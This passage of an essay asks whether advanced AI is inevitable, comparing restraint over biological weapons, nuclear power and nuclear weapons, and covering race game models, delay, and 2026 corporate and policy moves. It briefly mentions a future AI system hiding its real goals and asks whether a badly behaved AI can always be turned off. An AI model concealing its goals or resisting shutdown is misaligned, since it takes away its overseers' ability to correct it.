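Military doubts probably mattered more to Nixon, because they meant he would give up little by renouncing biological weapons. But they cannot fully explain his decision. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had indicated that germs released from aircraft could cause casualties over very large areas. The Soviet Union also had plenty of nuclear weapons as a substitute, yet its planners thought biological weapons worth an enormous investment.

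The Soviet breach shows that a treaty without inspections cannot stop a great power determined to cheat. Inspections might have worked, but nobody tried them. One side's renunciation may also fail to reassure the other. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who defected in 1992, recalled assuming that the Americans were cheating too. American officials suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk, but the United States did not resume making biological weapons. A determinist can fairly reply that nuclear weapons made this restraint safe, but if so, a state does not always have to match a rival's secret lead in a dangerous technology.

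More than 180 states now belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. In recent years the US government has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, but the convention has no inspectors, so outsiders have little means of checking whether the accusations are true.

### Nuclear power

Experts once thought nuclear power was as inevitable as some people now think AI is. In 1970 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, imagined a speech from 1995 in which the atom had become "the lifeblood of our society" (Undark, 2024). American utilities ordered about 250 reactors, nearly all before 1979, and cancelled about half. AI Impacts found that no US reactor begun after 1978 had been completed by 2023, apart from two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Nuclear plants still supply about 20% of the country's electricity.

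Cost was the immediate reason. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts mainly blames safety regulation, which grew stricter and often changed while a plant was under construction. From the early 1960s, opponents stopped individual plants, including one at Bodega Bay in California, but they never won a national ban. AI Impacts leaves open whether activists deliberately used regulation to raise costs or whether regulators had no incentive to keep them down.

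Some nuclear plants were cancelled for economic reasons rather than out of restraint. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis and interest rates rose, which hurt nuclear plants badly because most of their cost comes before they sell any power. Utilities were cancelling orders years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which gives a rough indication of how much of that cost comes from the setting rather than the technology. If construction makes up 80% of an American price of $150 per megawatt-hour, Korean construction costs would bring the price down to $60. AI Impacts uses this comparison to estimate what better regulation could achieve. The estimate is optimistic, because South Korea has also gained from building similar reactors one after another. But policy partly determines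 how much experience builders get. Reactors were getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, and learning slowed when construction did.

Germany's exit was more plainly a political choice. The country had 17 working reactors when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government shut eight that year and scheduled the rest for closure, and the last three stopped in April 2023. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing about half of the fleet added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. It valued the reduction in waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion. After Chernobyl, Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones.

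Barnett and colleagues reply that a society can easily restrain nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams are ready substitutes. Figures from AI Impacts largely support them. If the United States switched a fifth of its electricity from coal to cheaper nuclear power, it would save about $16 billion a year, only 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Replacing gas would save almost nothing. France, which had no oil of its own and was hit hard by the 1973 oil crisis, instead built reactors that now supply about 70% of its electricity.

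But the substitutes were cheap mainly for the people who paid the electricity bills. By the same estimate, using nuclear power in place of that coal would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. Countries therefore gave up a large benefit, but it was spread across so many people that no utility or minister could capture it. This makes the case limited evidence both for and against inevitability. Public opposition and regulation did hold back a technology of great value to society, but they did not have to overcome anyone who stood to make a fortune from it.

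Restraint has also begun to weaken. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out in 2025, though Taiwan completed one the same year. C3 News Magazine reports that in the United States, Constellation plans to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island and sell all its output to Microsoft, and Amazon is investing in small reactors in Virginia and Washington state. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power. If so, the revival supports the Mechanize argument, because resistance softened once rich companies wanted large amounts of steady electricity and were willing to pay for it.

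### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the decisive case. These weapons are orders of magnitude more powerful than any conventional alternative, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. The early record shows little restraint. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. A postwar American proposal for international control failed, and the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko later wrote that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

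In the early 1960s, most experts expected the bomb to keep spreading. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. Only nine countries have the bomb today, as Carl Robichaud, a philanthropic adviser on nuclear risk, points out in Asterisk. Four of the eight countries that Kennedy's defence secretary thought most likely to acquire it never did (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany), and a fifth, South Africa, built six weapons and then dismantled them.

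Maas, in Verfassungsblog, counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine nuclear states remain, so between 22 and 29 gave up, or about three-quarters. This proportion somewhat overstates restraint, because it counts a government that commissioned a study and lost interest the same as one that had nearly finished a weapon. Still, even half as many abandoned programmes would be hard to reconcile with the claim that efforts to prevent such a technology will fail.

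Alliances explain many of these decisions. The United States promised to defend allies that stayed non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. The Hoover Institution notes that West Germany could not have joined the Western alliance without renouncing the bomb, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have been less secure with one because of the hostility it would have provoked. Washington also pressed South Korea and Taiwan directly to end their secret programmes. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, but a protected country can rely on an ally's arsenal instead of building its own.

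Existing nuclear powers also made the bomb harder to get. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers mainly credit the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had 57 members at the end of 1970 and has 191 now. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it had little effective verification and several countries with active programmes refused to join. In Robichaud's account, the barriers became serious only after India's test in 1974, when supplier countries agreed on export controls and governments began to back them with sanctions and occasionally force. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. After 1974, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa acquired the bomb.

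Protection and coercion do not explain every case of restraint. Sweden, which was neutral and had the skills to build a bomb, dropped the idea in the 1960s, although its officers quietly expected Western help in a war. Argentina and Brazil were rivals outside any nuclear alliance, and in 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. South Africa disarmed as the fighting on its borders wound down and apartheid neared its end. Leaders in these countries seem to have decided that the bomb would bring more trouble than safety. Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring it may have mattered more than any other factor. But a country can keep such a norm most easily when its neighbours do too, so the norm's separate effect is hard to measure.

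Almost all of this restraint limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. The states that had the bomb kept building more, and at the end of the Cold War the two superpowers together held about 57,000 warheads. These states did abandon some designs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", for example, and the United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, though Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown one.

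The nuclear settlement may be less durable than its record suggests. Ukraine inherited the world's third largest stockpile in 1991 and, although it lacked operational control, could have developed its own programme, according to HCSS (2025). In 1994 it agreed to give up the weapons and received security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022, which gives other countries in Ukraine's position less reason to disarm. Enforcing the rules now involves open war, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Detection is also uncertain. Making bomb fuel requires large plants, but Iraq hid a programme from inspectors until 1991, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes an intensifying race between technologies for hiding such work and technologies for finding it.

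### The four cases compared

Ease of detection explains less than one might expect about where restraint held. A clinic could hide a cloning attempt far more easily than a state could hide a bomb programme, but restraint has held better for cloning. Restraint lasted best where the technology offered little advantage or where a country could get most of that advantage in another way.

| Case | Size and speed of advantage | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Durability |
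|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small; decades for a state, months for a parent | Fertility treatment, adoption | Low | No verified human clone since Dolly in 1997; one scientist broke the related taboo on edited babies in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Possibly large but unreliable; days | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very low | United States since 1969; Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
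| Nuclear power | Large for society, modest for the builder; years | Coal, gas, renewables | Very high | Italy since 1990, Germany since 2023; American slowdown now easing |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large; immediate once built | An ally's protection, for some states | Moderate | Most states for over 50 years; nine have the bomb |

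## How closely AI resembles the technologies that were restrained

AI looks hard to restrain by the measures that separated the four cases. Barnett and colleagues argue that a machine could in principle perform any task, so AI can raise output in nearly every part of the economy, and a country that refused it would quickly fall far behind. AI also lacks a substitute in their sense. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, but a country without AI can get general-purpose labour only from people, who take about twenty years to raise.

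The essay also treats the form AI will take as settled, although many people hope for tools that assist workers instead of agents that replace them. Barnett and colleagues argue that a person cleaning a room with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be there, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Firms that used the robots would outcompete the rest, much as military-economic adaptationism predicts.

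This argument compares AI with no AI at all. Most proposals for restraint would leave existing systems in use and stop only new frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the substitute for the next model would be the current one. Grace thinks that narrow applications of existing techniques could do a lot for medicine, and Semafor argues that current capabilities could drive years of growth even if frontier development stopped. The current model is a better substitute for some users than for others. A hospital might lose little by waiting for a better model, but an army might lose a great deal if its rival already had one.

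### Features that helped past restraint

Maas, who compiled the longest list of restrained technologies, is cautious about extending it to AI. In Verfassungsblog, Maas names three features that seem to have helped restrain past technologies and that AI either lacks or has only weakly.

Some restrained technologies had a long development path with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way. AI companies sell each generation of models and can spend the income on the next. Some restrained technologies were also controlled by a single institution. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA dropped its ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Nobody could end AI research that way now, because several companies in the United States and China train advanced models.

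Maas's remaining feature, public aversion, is the one AI most plausibly has. In a British survey that Grace quotes, only two of eight stories about AI's future excited people more than they worried them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who reject technological determinism, refer to high public anxiety about AI in many countries. But they also cite a study in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024. People who worry about a technology but still use it are less likely to hold it back than neighbours are to hold back a planned reactor.

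In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. The core techniques are public, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that limiting who has powerful AI would delay its spread by a few months at most, and that governments should focus on defences such as better cybersecurity and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

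That is a good argument against relying on secrecy or export controls. It is a weaker argument against a halt at the frontier, because the gap measures how fast followers catch up with a leader whose products and methods they can study. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to find the next step themselves, and nobody knows how long that would take.

### What Dafoe thinks people can steer

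Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, doubts that people can greatly change when an AI breakthrough happens. Researchers understood how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors, long before computers were cheap enough to make it useful. Once computing was cheap, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would probably have found the method soon even if it hadn't already been known.

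The order of inventions may be easier to change. Engineers could have designed the seatbelt before the car, and Dafoe sees AI safety research as a similar attempt to have the protection ready early. This is hard because someone has to find two feasible paths, predict the consequences of each, and pick one that others would not have taken anyway. Companies also have commercial reasons to do some safety work. Safety-minded researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but chatbots needed something like it to be good products. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers it might have arrived two years later. A better target for safety research is therefore a problem that companies won't solve in time just by improving today's products, such as a future system that hides its real goals.

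Dafoe also recommends asking hard questions before large investments, since sunk costs make a path difficult to leave, and puts great weight on global coordination. If developers could make AI behave as intended only within certain limits, countries that coordinated could still use it safely by keeping it within them. Without coordination, great powers might use even perfectly obedient AI in a war. On this view, it is most important to steer the competition itself, which the theory of military-economic adaptationism takes as given.

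### Grace's race models

Whether competition pushes everyone to build AI depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Grace shows this with a series of simple games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both end up 1 worse off than if neither had.

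Grace then adds a probability *p* that any building causes a catastrophe, in which everyone loses 10 and there is nothing to take. A lone builder loses 1 by building, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, but both lose 1 and face the risk of catastrophe. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe.

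| Your choice | The other abstains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Abstain | 0 | −10 |

Grace worked through the case *p* = 0.5, where building alone yields −1 and building together yields −6 each, so each player does best to copy the other. The thresholds for other values of *p* follow from the same payoffs.

- Below 0.45, a player always builds.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, a player builds if the other does and abstains if the other does.
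- Above 0.9, a player never builds.

The kind of agreement that could work differs between these ranges. At *p* = 0.1, two players who both build lose 2 each, so both would gain by agreeing to stop. But either could then make 7 by cheating, so the agreement needs enforcement. At *p* = 0.5, a player who trusts the other to abstain has no reason to cheat, so reassurance would be enough.

Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Taken literally, that puts the world well inside the range where the model predicts an arms race. But Grace made up the payoffs, and notes that the loss from human extinction would be more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss is set at 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile at a *p* of about 0.08. The upper threshold stays at 0.9, because a player whose rival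 is building faces the catastrophe anyway. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which each player would abstain if the other did, but doesn't make either more willing to abstain while the other builds.

The most serious omission is disagreement about *p*. Suppose one player puts it at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. The optimist builds. The pessimist then expects to lose 9 by building and 10 by abstaining, so the pessimist builds too, despite believing that disaster is likely. Real disagreement is at least this wide. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude because forecasters have no comparable past events or precise model to work from.

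The disagreement may also make restraint harder, because experts who want advanced AI soon tend to be more confident that it can be controlled. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave it 1.8. If builders and funders resemble the first group, the people deciding whether to stop see the least reason to. Grace hopes that good information will bring estimates of the risk together. People need no treaty against eating sand, because almost everyone can see that it is a bad idea. A shared view of the danger could restrain AI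 in the same way if the evidence became very clear before the danger arrived.

The game also has only two players, who choose once and cannot talk to, inspect or punish each other. It treats building as a single act, although companies improve AI in many profitable steps, and it assumes that *p* does not depend on how careful the builder is. Grace's spreadsheet model addresses this last assumption by letting each player divide effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who puts all its effort into safety gives up a 50% chance of finishing first, but half of that safety work also protects the rival's system. The player's best choice is maximum safety. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety research, which a reckless rival might not do. Grace says the models probably aren't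 very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether racing is worthwhile.

### The value of delay

Barnett and colleagues hold that barriers to a technology "only delay the inevitable". Grace replies that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, although a finite delay could be long. An extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and the delay would help if even a tiny part of that went into useful work on safety or policy. Relations between governments can change in a year, and public opinion changed within weeks in February 2020. Grace also suspects that regulation and public distaste often delay a technology by much more than a year or two. The earlier cases support this, although few involved rewards as large and quick as AI's.

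Delay also has drawbacks. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, some of whom would die during a delay. A pause could also achieve less than its length suggests. Grace acknowledges that if money and hardware kept accumulating during a pause, developers might advance faster after it ended. Safety research may also be most productive shortly before dangerous systems exist, in which case it would be better to save the delay for then. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of either point. The reply therefore refutes the claim that delay is worthless, but it doesn't settle whether a particular pause at a particular time would do more good than harm.

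### Belief in inevitability as a cause

In the middle range of Grace's game, a player's choice depends on what the other seems likely to do. At *p* = 0.5, building has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is more than 20% likely to build. Anyone who thinks AI is inevitable puts that chance close to 100%. So two players who would both rather have no AI can build it just because each believes that nobody can stop it.

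*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. The paper traces the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the gains from superintelligence were so large that people would stop at nothing to get it first. Governments have adopted similar language. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. The study described a "lock-in" in which investments require returns and promises have to be fulfilled.

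These works study what people wrote, so they cannot show that any company or government would otherwise have slowed down. Companies also build AI because customers pay for it. And believing that a technology will spread does not always make it spread. Experts in the early 1960s thought the bomb would keep spreading, but it mostly did not. Under Grace's payoffs, belief should matter a good deal when players would abstain if others did, and hardly at all when building is the better choice whatever others do.

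Narayanan and Kapoor think people exaggerate the AI race. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by cutting corners on safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence. AI accidents, like nuclear power accidents, mostly hurt people nearby, so a government has good reason to regulate even if its rivals don't. But Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing how people use AI, and they explicitly exclude military AI, where competition is likely to be fiercest. They are nearly as pessimistic as Barnett and colleagues about whether anyone can stop powerful AI from spreading.

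### What companies and governments did in 2026

The clearest act of restraint by a company in 2026 came in October, when the Beijing company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it less useful to hackers. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the model scored 81% on the company's hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. The week before, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot's decision resembles what AI Impacts calls a resisted technological temptation, since most of the harm would have fallen on other people, but the company gave up little because it kept the model's general coding ability and still published the weights. By Moonshot's own account, the new model was still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor,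 so the precautions slowed the growth of hacking ability without stopping it.

Anthropic and OpenAI held back knowledge instead. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they told the US government and will not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) adds that they are restricting access to the research.

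Two laboratories found such weaknesses independently, so a third probably will too, and according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy can still help because even a temporary delay is useful, much as Grace argued. It gives organisations time to move to newer cryptography that the findings do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

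Both measures limit one dangerous capability or the spread of one kind of finding. Neither slows the development of more capable general-purpose AI, and a company can adopt such limits without losing its competitive position. They are closer to nuclear powers' decisions to abandon particular weapon designs than to a decision not to have nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. A law that bound only American companies would leave their foreign rivals free to continue.

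The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, addresses that problem in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan asks the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with checks against cheating. Semafor called the checks "pretty far-out" and compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The plan does at least address the right problem, because in Grace's game a player in the middle range will abstain if it is confident that the other is abstaining too.

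Neither government has agreed to anything of the kind. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Companies kept releasing stronger models through the autumn. Meta announced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, in October, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can now run and modify it, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government later decides.
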